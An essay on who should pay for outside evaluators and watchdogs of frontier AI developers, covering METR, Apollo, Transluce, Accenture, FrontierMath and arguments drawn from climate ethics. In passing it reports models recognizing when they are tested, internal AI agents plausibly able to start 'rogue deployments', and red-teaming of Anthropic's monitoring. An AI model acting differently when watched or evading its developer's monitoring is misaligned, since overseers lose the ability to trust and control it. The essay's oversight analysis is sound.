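# Should AI developers fund the evaluators and watchdogs that scrutinize them?

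## What do outside evaluators and watchdogs do, and what do they need?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their own models and publish part of what they find. Outside organizations also examine the models and the companies. They bring expertise and correct for a weakness of self-assessment. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer pursues speed and market position while it decides whether its own system is too risky to release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, found few organizations able to do such assessments rigorously and securely, and no technical standards for testing what frontier models can do.

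No one has settled who should pay for the work, either. The answer depends on what the work involves, what it costs, and at what points the company being examined can skew the result.

### Who does the scrutinizing

| | What it examines | Does it need the developer's cooperation? | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | A model's abilities and behavior, or a developer's safety practices | Yes for unreleased models and internal records, no for models already public | The developer, and the public if a report appears |
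| Auditor | Whether a company's claims are true, or its conduct meets a set standard | Yes, because most of the evidence is internal | Boards, regulators, investors, insurers, customers |
| Government testing institute | Mainly capabilities that could be dangerous | Yes for tests before release | Governments first, then the developer |
| Watchdog | Developers' public conduct, and other people's findings about them | Usually not | The public, journalists, legislators |

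METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do without human help, is the best-known evaluator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluations that the group did from March 2023 to September 2026. METR did twelve in partnership with the developer and three with no company involvement, all on Chinese models that anyone could download. So an evaluator can test a public model without the developer's help, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one.

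Auditing in the strict sense has barely begun. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science: companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and no settled method measures whether a model might try to undermine human control. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful, but they concede much of this in their four-level scale of assurance. They place the best current practice on the lowest level and consider the top two out of reach for now. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

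Governments run their own testing bodies. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its purpose is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. It belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the British institute and its American counterpart found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is some of the better evidence that outside testing is useful.

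Watchdogs mostly argue from evidence that others gathered. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning nonprofit, backed draft European rules that would let officials inspect a model's internals, and cited METR's published experience to explain why ordinary access falls short. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* used another METR report to press Congress to make outside evaluation mandatory. A watchdog that takes no money from developers can therefore still repeat any distortion in an evaluator's report.

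### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's study of Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows the usual stages. It began with the question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. The worry is that models that help build their successors could advance faster than the safety work. The developer can first affect the outcome when the two sides agree on the scope, and no standard terms limit what it can ask for. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off contracts, rarely public, that leave developers substantial influence over an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A company can avoid an awkward question without forbidding it, by steering the evaluator toward an easier one or setting a deadline too early for the evaluator to answer the original.

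The evaluator then needs access to the developer's systems and staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six had company equipment and workspace by October. Only the developer can supply the unreleased models, the internal data and the time of staff who can explain them. Evaluators therefore depend on the developer for access even when they take none of its money.

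Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how much work the estimate took. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked from August 12 to October 29, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers measure model use. METR used most of them for data analysis.

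METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On METR's main measure, a benchmark index, progress had sped up 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices of analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A range that wide leaves a lot to judgment, which an evaluator's sympathies could bias without anyone falsifying a number, and METR dealt with this by publishing the range.

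If METR had been testing a model directly, more of the cost would have gone into building and running tasks. OpenAI explains that current models use tools and work through many steps, so their scores depend partly on the "harness", the surrounding software that controls which tools a model has, how it recovers from mistakes and how much computing power it may use. An evaluator that can only afford a poor harness, or a few short runs, may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Some subjects also require scarce specialists, such as biologists to write the questions and judge the answers in a test of whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

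Next, Anthropic reviewed the draft. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could speed up other developers. METR could still share its broadest conclusions freely, and it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings relied on the redacted material.

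The report came out on November 5, with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Such disclosures let readers judge how much weight to give a finding. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works, proposed that every evaluation report state who the evaluator was, the scope and methods of the evaluation, the access and resources available, how the integrity of the process was protected, and who reviewed the work.

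### Ways for a developer to pay

The expenses in that story are salaries, computing, expert labor and the time of the developer's own employees. A developer can help cover them in four ways, which differ mainly in how much the company still decides after it agrees to pay.

A fee buys a defined service. The company chooses the evaluator, agrees on the price and can hire someone else next time. A donation isn't tied to a particular piece of work, so the recipient has more freedom day to day. But a recipient that has built its budget around the donation has reason to worry about whether the company will give again.

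Developers can also give support in kind, supplying computing, equipment or workspace instead of cash. Evaluators who refuse fees often accept this. METR's general policy is to take no compensation for its evaluations but to accept access and tokens. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which neither the nonprofit nor its staff take payment, but OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices, infrastructure and temporary workspace. Free computing is less of a temptation than a fee because it adds nothing to anyone's salary, but it is still worth money to the evaluator, and the developer can stop supplying it.

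A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry, set by law. The company has to pay even if it dislikes the evaluator, and someone else decides where the money goes. None of the other three takes both decisions away from the company.

### How evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, briefly, just before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models covertly work against their developers, gives three reasons why this is too little in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen then. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs, and testing the model alone can't reveal those. Third,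 models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence than before. Apollo Research (2026) had already warned in May that without deeper access, outsiders might soon be unable to make or check rigorous claims about loss of control.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial of deeper scrutiny, letting METR examine how they used AI internally. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", though not to make them very robust. Scrutiny takes up the developer's time as well as the evaluator's, and METR thanked the companies' staff for their substantial effort.

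Over the following months, models misbehaved in a series of incidents. One involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo notes that this incident arose much too early in development for a test of the finished model to have caught it. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. In this arrangement, called embedded evaluation, the evaluator's staff work inside the developer, with access that is supposed to approach an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's pledge at length, including its comparison with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

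Some evaluators have access closer to an employee's than others do. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. It also mentioned the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's pledge in September, and on November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The four also do not all write for the same audience. Mowshowitz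 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and likens its role to contract work.

The change makes evaluation more expensive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, or about two person-years if all six work full time. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come to roughly half a person-year, for one question at one company. Developers release new models several times a year, and each may need a new evaluation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators get too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

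Independence also matters more when an evaluator analyzes a developer's internal records. A skeptic can rerun a test of a public model, but nobody outside can repeat an analysis of internal records, especially when the developer has redacted the evidence, so readers have to take the evaluator's word for it.

### What independence means

People who argue over whether an evaluator is independent often mean different things by the word. Some mean financial independence, which an evaluator has if it could carry on without a developer's support. Others mean freedom to choose the questions and methods, or freedom to publish, which must include publishing unfavorable findings and the evidence for them.

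An evaluator can have one of these freedoms without the others. METR took no fee from Anthropic and published its conclusions, but could not publish most of the evidence it thought most telling. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the three reviewers worked solely from its internal report, so the company had already chosen nearly everything they saw. At OpenAI, the difficulty is with questions and methods. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that a narrowed scope might leave it unable to determine whether the models can act against users. A watchdog that takes no developer money has all three freedoms but usually lacks access.

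Money affects the first of these most directly, but it also affects the others. An evaluator that needs its contract renewed may drop a question without being asked, or soften a sentence in the final draft. Gyges would add personal ties to the list, which refusing payment does not remove, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

Philanthropy has covered evaluators' salaries so far, but it is unpredictable and too small to support an evaluation industry that can grow with demand, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. Embedded teams will need more money than short tests did, and they will need it every year and at several companies at once. Frontier developers, whose models and conduct the evaluators examine, are best able to provide that money.

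## Who pays for the scrutiny of AI developers today?

Donors and governments have paid most of the cost so far. Developers provide free access and computing, and they pay some fees but seldom publish the amounts. This may soon change, because in September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture to evaluate its models, and the sums the two companies announced are many times what METR has raised.

### Living on donations

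METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to its *Why donate?*, it also cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In an older appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, however, METR was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as senior decision-makers were excluded and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

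The money comes mainly from foundations and wealthy individuals. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced its first large grant, about $17 million. The grant came from roughly $38 million raised by the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research organization RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR has since found fundraising much easier. A funding notice of August 14, 2026, listed among METR's *Updates*, reported around $71 million in commitments raised over the previous six months. Its named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds, including those of Longview Philanthropy. METR also receives public money through donations from Britain's AI Security Institute and a contract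 to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks, which provides a small part of its income.

METR uses free tokens from developers for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and thinks METR could make many millions of dollars by reselling them, though he is sure it wouldn't. If he is right about the value, the developers together are among METR's larger supporters, even though none has given it cash.

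Turning down the developers' money makes it harder for METR to hire, as its leaders explained in the same appeal. Companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of how they trained the models and built the safeguards, and METR has to compete with frontier developers for people who can judge such arguments. Its leaders called growing the team the central constraint on publishing more and better research, and said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. Gyges, citing a figure METR gave the press, puts the staff at about 35 and thinks only a small fraction of them work directly on model evaluations. The $71 million in commitments is about $2 million for each of those 35 people, so money may limit METR less now than when it wrote the appeal. But the commitments may have to last several years, and a nonprofit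 can't offer researchers shares, as Anthropic and OpenAI can.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on November 3, 2026, by contrast allows it to take money from developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations, as long as it discloses this. In 2025, 6% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing, and Transluce had not yet carried out a paid evaluation when it updated the policy. Under METR's current rule, Transluce would have had to refuse the entire 38%.

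Transluce accepts no funding that would give a funder editorial control or rule out a line of research, and it holds no equity in AI developers. Anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, directly or through a spouse or dependent, may not evaluate that developer's systems. When Transluce publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received money from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. Including competitors is sensible because a reader might suspect a group with many donors at Anthropic of being too hard on OpenAI as well as too easy on Anthropic.

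Gifts from employees differ from gifts from their employer because Anthropic's management can't cancel them, and the donors may well want tougher scrutiny than their managers do. Still, people who hold much of their wealth in one company's shares have similar interests, and they could all give less if the shares fell. The 38% is a minimum for money that originated in AI companies, because Transluce counts a donor as a developer employee only if the person worked for a developer at the time of the gift. Someone who left Anthropic in March and donated Anthropic shares in April would not be counted.

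### What developers pay testers

OpenAI pays some of the outsiders who test its models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers compensation to all of its third-party assessors and that some decline. The compensation may be direct payment or subsidized use of its models, for instance through credits, and OpenAI promises that no payment depends on the results. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey of developers, OpenAI also said that it had paid private consultants "in some instances" and had not conditioned payment on the content of their findings.

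That promise rules out a bonus for a good report, but OpenAI can still decide whom to hire next time. In the survey, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model but did not say which of them it had paid. Zhipu AI and xAI answered the same question. One had commissioned no outside testing, and the other preferred not to name its testers.

The contracts help explain why prices are so hard to find. OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with testers, and one lists "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" among the things a tester must keep confidential, so a tester who signed it presumably could not publish its fee. The excerpts also allow OpenAI, in some cases, to own the tester's work and license it back for noncommercial research. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these excerpts, since few developers have published such terms.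 But an outsider would have to ask the evaluator how much of its income comes from one developer, and this contract could prevent the evaluator from answering. Transluce's policy addresses part of the problem by requiring a developer to disclose that it paid for an evaluation whenever it relies on the results, including to satisfy a regulator.

Apollo Research started in 2023 on philanthropic grants, including one from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It examined OpenAI's o3 for scheming and strategic deception. OpenAI says it offers payment to every assessor, so it has presumably offered to pay Apollo, but it is unclear from OpenAI's statements whether Apollo accepted.

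Commercial evaluators are more straightforward because they openly work for money. Irregular, which tested o3's hacking abilities under its former name, Pattern Labs, announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. Venture capital lets a company hire quickly without seeking funding from a developer or a foundation. But the investors expect a return, and developers are among the most obvious customers for evaluations.

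A developer can also buy tests and let others draw the conclusions. In 2024, The Stack reported, Anthropic launched a program inviting outsiders to propose new evaluations, which successful applicants would try out in a pilot lasting a few weeks. Anthropic would then either scale up the work or sign a letter of intent to buy the finished product. The evaluations were meant for governments, researchers and other laboratories as well. Paying for a test looks safer than paying for a finding, because anyone can run the test and get their own result, but this holds only if the buyer doesn't gain an advantage on the test. OpenAI's purchase of a mathematics benchmark showed how easily doubts about this can arise.

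### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred original and very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch had developed the problems with more than sixty mathematicians and kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers in training. The best models of the time solved less than 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%, and many people took this as one of the strongest signs of the model's ability.

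Epoch disclosed only around then, in a new version of its paper, that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. In January 2025 a critic on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. He said its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch was holding back to check results independently. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them.

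Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke its word. The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between that result and OpenAI's 25% is weak evidence of cheating, though some people took it as proof. OpenAI had tested a different model in December, had probably used more computing power, and had used a different set of problems. The harm came from keeping OpenAI's role secret. For the first weeks, people judged the 25% score without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the answers. The mathematicians couldn't consider OpenAI's role when they decided whether to contribute. Prompt disclosure would have fully solved the problem for the mathematicians but only partly for readers, who would still have had to rely on a verbal promise.

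Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with dates and amounts. Coefficient Giving, a very large donor, gave $8.5 million in April 2025, $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centers, $600,000 in July for computing and $22.7 million in October. It also gave $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025, two months after the dispute.

### Anthropic and Accenture

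On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over the next five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation.

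Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story, says the companies are "committing" the money, but Anthropic itself uses the word "expect". The investment is in capacity, which could include training Accenture's staff or building tools that Accenture later sells to others, so the $2 billion can't all be counted as spending on examinations of Anthropic. Even so, Anthropic's half comes to $200 million a year if it spreads the spending evenly, nearly three times all the commitments that METR raised in its record six months.

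Accenture's half is harder to explain as a cost of scrutiny. The company is putting $1 billion of its own money into evaluation, so it presumably expects to sell a lot of it, and its shares rose 7% in after-hours trading on the news. Its customers will mostly be AI developers or companies that use their models. Buyers of assurance want rigor, which gives Accenture a reason to build a reputation for it, but Accenture also has a reason to avoid becoming known for embarrassing its clients.

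Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will pay for the work directly for now and thinks pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. That account is fair, since Anthropic's choice in September was to pay an evaluator itself or rely on donors who were already funding METR and had much less to spend.

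But it did not have to choose this evaluator. Accenture is a large customer of Anthropic, and Stanciuc describes it as the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two companies are also business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that they were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help other companies adopt Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, they would be warning clients off a product that their own colleagues were recommending.

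Four weeks later, Anthropic said its evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture does well on financial independence. Its yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so even if it received all of Anthropic's $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its revenue. Accenture could give up the contract, which a small evaluator with one big client could not do. Its operational independence is more doubtful because its programmers use Claude Code on such a large scale. Neither condition covers the joint business, which accounts for most of Accenture's interest in Claude's reputation.

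### What governments spend

Governments can pay for testing without asking developers for money, and Britain has spent the most. In 2023 it put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and the institute has since received about £66 million a year. The United States has spent far less. In March 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Canada launched an institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

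If Anthropic spends its $1 billion evenly, its yearly spending will be more than double the British institute's budget and twenty times the sum Congress set aside. The comparison isn't exact, because the British institute also does its own research and funds other people's. But it gives a rough idea of what a single developer can spend compared with the governments that are supposed to check it. Public institutes don't depend on a developer renewing a contract, but they do depend on the next government budget.

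| Payer | Recipient and form of funding | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations, individuals and the British government | METR: donations, with commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026 | METR refuses money from AI companies and from employees of frontier developers |
| Several frontier developers | METR: free access and tokens, value unpublished | METR takes no cash from them and discloses the support |
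| Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic | Transluce: unrestricted donations, 38% of revenue in 2025 | Transluce publishes the shares, recuses staff with conflicts and allows no editorial control |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI: grants, including $22.7 million in October 2026 | Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more |
| OpenAI | Outside testers: fees or credits, amounts unpublished | OpenAI never makes payment depend on results |
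| OpenAI | Epoch AI: payment for FrontierMath problems, 2024 | A held-back set of problems and a verbal promise not to train on the rest |
| Anthropic | Accenture: direct funding, within an expected investment of at least $1 billion over five years | Anthropic wants evaluators without equity in it or dependence on it |
| British government | AI Security Institute: about £66 million a year | Public budget, which developers do not set |

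### Donors who own AI shares

METR's rule bars funding from developers and their employees, but an investor in a developer may still donate. Bak-Coleman (2026) thinks this matters a great deal. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* responds to an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations whose AEF-1 standard Transluce follows, called on frontier companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman mapped the links among AI companies, charities and the forum's members. In the pattern he found repeatedly, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help set up evaluators, and staff move among all three. He asks how people would feel if a charity with oil money paid for "Cleaner Futures" to inspect BP and Shell. He argues that putting a nonprofit between the investor and the evaluator does not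 obviously remove the investor's influence.

Gyges made a more specific version of the argument about METR in September. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic. Under its old name, it funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges acknowledges that METR has mostly cut that tie, and Coefficient Giving is not among the supporters METR names on its website. But he believes $10 million of Coefficient Giving's money has reached METR through RAND, and suspects this was always the intention. The record supports only part of this. Longterm Wiki (2026), a third-party database, lists a $10 million grant over three years to RAND in September 2025 for its work on Canary, the project RAND shares with METR. The entry doesn't show how much went on to METR, and Gyges admits he can't prove there was an understanding.

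Anthropic's first large funding round, announced in May 2021, was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to METR, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which METR also lists as a supporter. So METR must refuse $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic but can accept a large grant that originates with one of the company's first investors.

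The size of the stakes is harder to determine. Anthropic put the whole 2021 round at $124 million without breaking it down by investor, and later rounds have diluted everyone's share. *Forbes* reported in 2025 that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved Anthropic shares worth roughly $500 million into a nonprofit vehicle. Anthropic's value has risen steeply since. Gyges calls it a trillion-dollar business, and at that valuation a 0.1% stake would be worth $1 billion. Such stakes could easily be worth more than everything their owners have given to evaluators.

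Bak-Coleman expects the objection that some of the billionaires have put their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that he is criticizing the structure, whatever the individuals have done or intended, and that public trust matters as well as actual influence. I find the point about charitable vehicles stronger than he allows. A donor who has given the shares away can't get richer if Anthropic does well. The charity would have more to give away, but that is a much weaker motive for wanting a flattering report than personal profit.

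These donors mostly fund evaluators because they are worried about AI, and an investor who only wanted to protect the share price would have little reason to fund a search for problems. In March 2026, a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. This is only modest evidence of METR's independence, because a company may be glad to learn of a weakness that it can fix. It would also be hard to bar every investor from funding evaluators. Anyone with a pension probably owns a little of Google, Microsoft and Meta, so a workable rule would have to exclude only people with large, direct holdings.

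None of these replies removes the conflict of interest, which exists whether or not it has swayed anyone. Neither Bak-Coleman nor Gyges points to a finding that a donor changed. Bias could also come from sincere belief rather than greed. Someone who invested in Anthropic because they believed it would be the most careful developer might expect evaluators to agree, and might prefer to fund those who already do. How much this matters for METR depends on how much of its budget comes from such people. Epoch publishes the amounts its large donors give, so readers can see how heavily it relies on Coefficient Giving. METR lists its supporters without amounts, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic's early investors supply 2% of its money or half.

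## Do developers owe this money?

Developers' wealth does not by itself oblige them to fund scrutiny. They are a natural source of funding because they have far more money than the donors who pay for it now. Those donors may also stop paying, and some of them hold shares in the companies that evaluators examine.

Philosophers have debated a similar question in climate ethics, namely who should pay for cutting emissions and for the damage already done. According to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*, they have largely converged on three principles. Polluters should pay in proportion to what they caused, the wealthy in proportion to their wealth, and people who benefited from the polluting activities should pay too. Each principle has a counterpart for AI developers. The polluter principle is the strongest, although it needs some changes.

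### The risk they create

Applied to AI, the polluter-pays principle becomes an argument about assurance:

1. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk for gain owes them good reason to believe that the risk is under control.
2. Frontier developers expose the public to serious risks for gain.
3. A developer's own word is not reason enough, because the developer has an interest in the answer and holds most of the evidence.
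4. So developers owe the public outside scrutiny, and they should bear its cost.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) reaches much the same conclusion and adds an economic reason from Steven Shavell, who studied safety regulation in the 1980s. People who do risky things usually know more about the risks than anyone else, yet they may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Making them pay for checks makes them bear some of that cost. A flat fee would do this badly, because a company could build a more dangerous model without paying more. A fee that rises with the amount of testing a model needs gives the company some reason to build models whose safety is easier to verify.

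Someone who thinks today's models are mostly harmless will reject the second premise, and might say that a developer should pay only for harm it has already done. The comparison with pollution is imperfect here, because a polluter has already put something into the air, whereas a developer may not have hurt anyone. Drug companies are a closer match. Since 1992 they have paid fees toward the American drug regulator's review of their clinical trials, and they pay for safe drugs as well as dangerous ones, because nobody can tell which drugs are safe before they are reviewed. The risks of AI are also not purely hypothetical. Kalkar and colleagues list breaches from recent months in which AI agents hacked into government data and leaked users' information.

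Users create some of the risk too. A hospital can install a sound model carelessly, and a criminal can misuse one. Kalkar and colleagues want companies that adopt AI tools to contribute as well, once the market for evaluating those tools has grown. But evaluators have recently been trying to examine unreleased models that developers use internally. No customer shares the blame for those, so the developer should pay the whole cost of checking them. For released models, some of the cost will reach customers through higher prices, whatever the law says. That seems fair, because that share falls on people who buy the product rather than on people who never use it.

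The argument is much stronger for funding evaluators and auditors than for funding watchdogs. A campaign to pause AI development may be worthwhile, but it doesn't show the public whether a particular model's safeguards work, and a company doesn't owe its opponents funding. A watchdog that checks whether developers have kept their safety promises has a better claim, because its work does provide assurance.

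Many people will say that oversight is the state's job. How much risk the public should bear is a political decision, and voters can remove politicians who make it badly, whereas nobody elected METR or Accenture. A government can also compel a company to hand over records, which no contractor can do, and it can pay inspectors from general taxation so that they don't depend on the companies they inspect. A developer that volunteers to pay for private scrutiny might weaken the case for a public inspectorate. On this view, developers owe only their taxes and their cooperation with inspectors.

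This is a good argument about who should have the final say, but it doesn't settle who should pay. The American government decides which drugs are safe, and drug companies still help pay for the review. AI experts also seem to see responsibility as shared between government and industry. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated general-purpose AI developers the most responsible for addressing most risks, and gave governments high ratings too. The study defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so the ratings are only partly a moral judgment.

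Governments may also need outside help with the work. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* gives the usual case for private verifiers: agencies understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and rules fixed in advance go out of date. The essay opposes letting developers choose the verifiers.

A company still has this obligation while no inspectorate exists. In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person and injuring several. As Tech Policy Press recounts, more than twenty entrepreneurs then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies. It would have been wrong for them to keep running unchecked boilers until a law required inspections.

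### The trust they profit from

A different argument starts from what developers gain:

1. Anyone who profits from public trust should pay for what makes the trust justified.
2. Developers profit from public trust.
3. Outside scrutiny is part of what would justify that trust.
4. So developers should pay for outside scrutiny.

Businesses give AI models their code and their customers' records, and legislators have so far let developers make most safety decisions. Both require some trust in developers, and the public seems to want more from them in return. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans favored mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if the standards slowed development.

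It is less clear how much of the developers' income depends on trust. People often buy useful things from companies they distrust, and probably many of those who answered the poll use a chatbot every week. A developer could also escape the argument by telling customers to use its models at their own risk. It would then no longer be trading on their trust, but bystanders would be in as much danger as before. This argument is therefore weaker than the one about risk, but it does apply well to a developer that lets no evaluators in. When evaluators find that several other companies' safeguards work, the whole industry looks safer, and that developer profits from trust that others paid for.

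The main worry is that developers gain legitimacy by paying for scrutiny. A developer that pays can tell customers and legislators that outsiders are watching it. That claim sounds reassuring even before the outsiders have found anything, and even if they see little or can publish less. It is more convincing if the evaluators are honest and well known. To a company that fears strict regulation, this reassurance could be worth much more than the fee. Bak-Coleman asks whether today's evaluators are legitimate or have "simply manufactured the appearance of independence".

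Funding evaluators can give a company legitimacy it hasn't earned. If a rigorous evaluator with good access finds that a model's safeguards work, the company deserves to look better, just as a restaurant does after passing a surprise inspection. But if the evaluator saw only what the company chose to show, the company has paid for something other than what it owes. Developers owe the public well-founded confidence, and money is only a means to it. A developer that spent $1 billion on scrutiny nobody had good reason to believe would not have met any of that obligation. Anthropic accepts part of this. It wrote in September that embedded evaluators do not reduce its accountability and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

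Even honest and competent scrutiny might still make legislators less eager to pass a law, and nobody knows how large that effect would be. Developers that pay should therefore also support compulsory scrutiny, and legislators should be suspicious of any that offer payment as a substitute.

### What they can afford

The third argument ignores who caused the problem and asks who could solve it:

1. Anyone who can meet a serious and unmet need at small cost ought to do so.
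2. The need for outside scrutiny of frontier AI is serious and unmet.
3. Developers could meet it at small cost.
4. So developers ought to pay for it.

Decent evidence suggests that the need is unmet. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Of the 519 evaluations it could map, 68% were the developers' own. There were few outside evaluators, and different developers often used the same ones. This doesn't prove a shortage, because developers ought to do a lot of testing themselves. Money would let evaluators hire more people, but they also need access.

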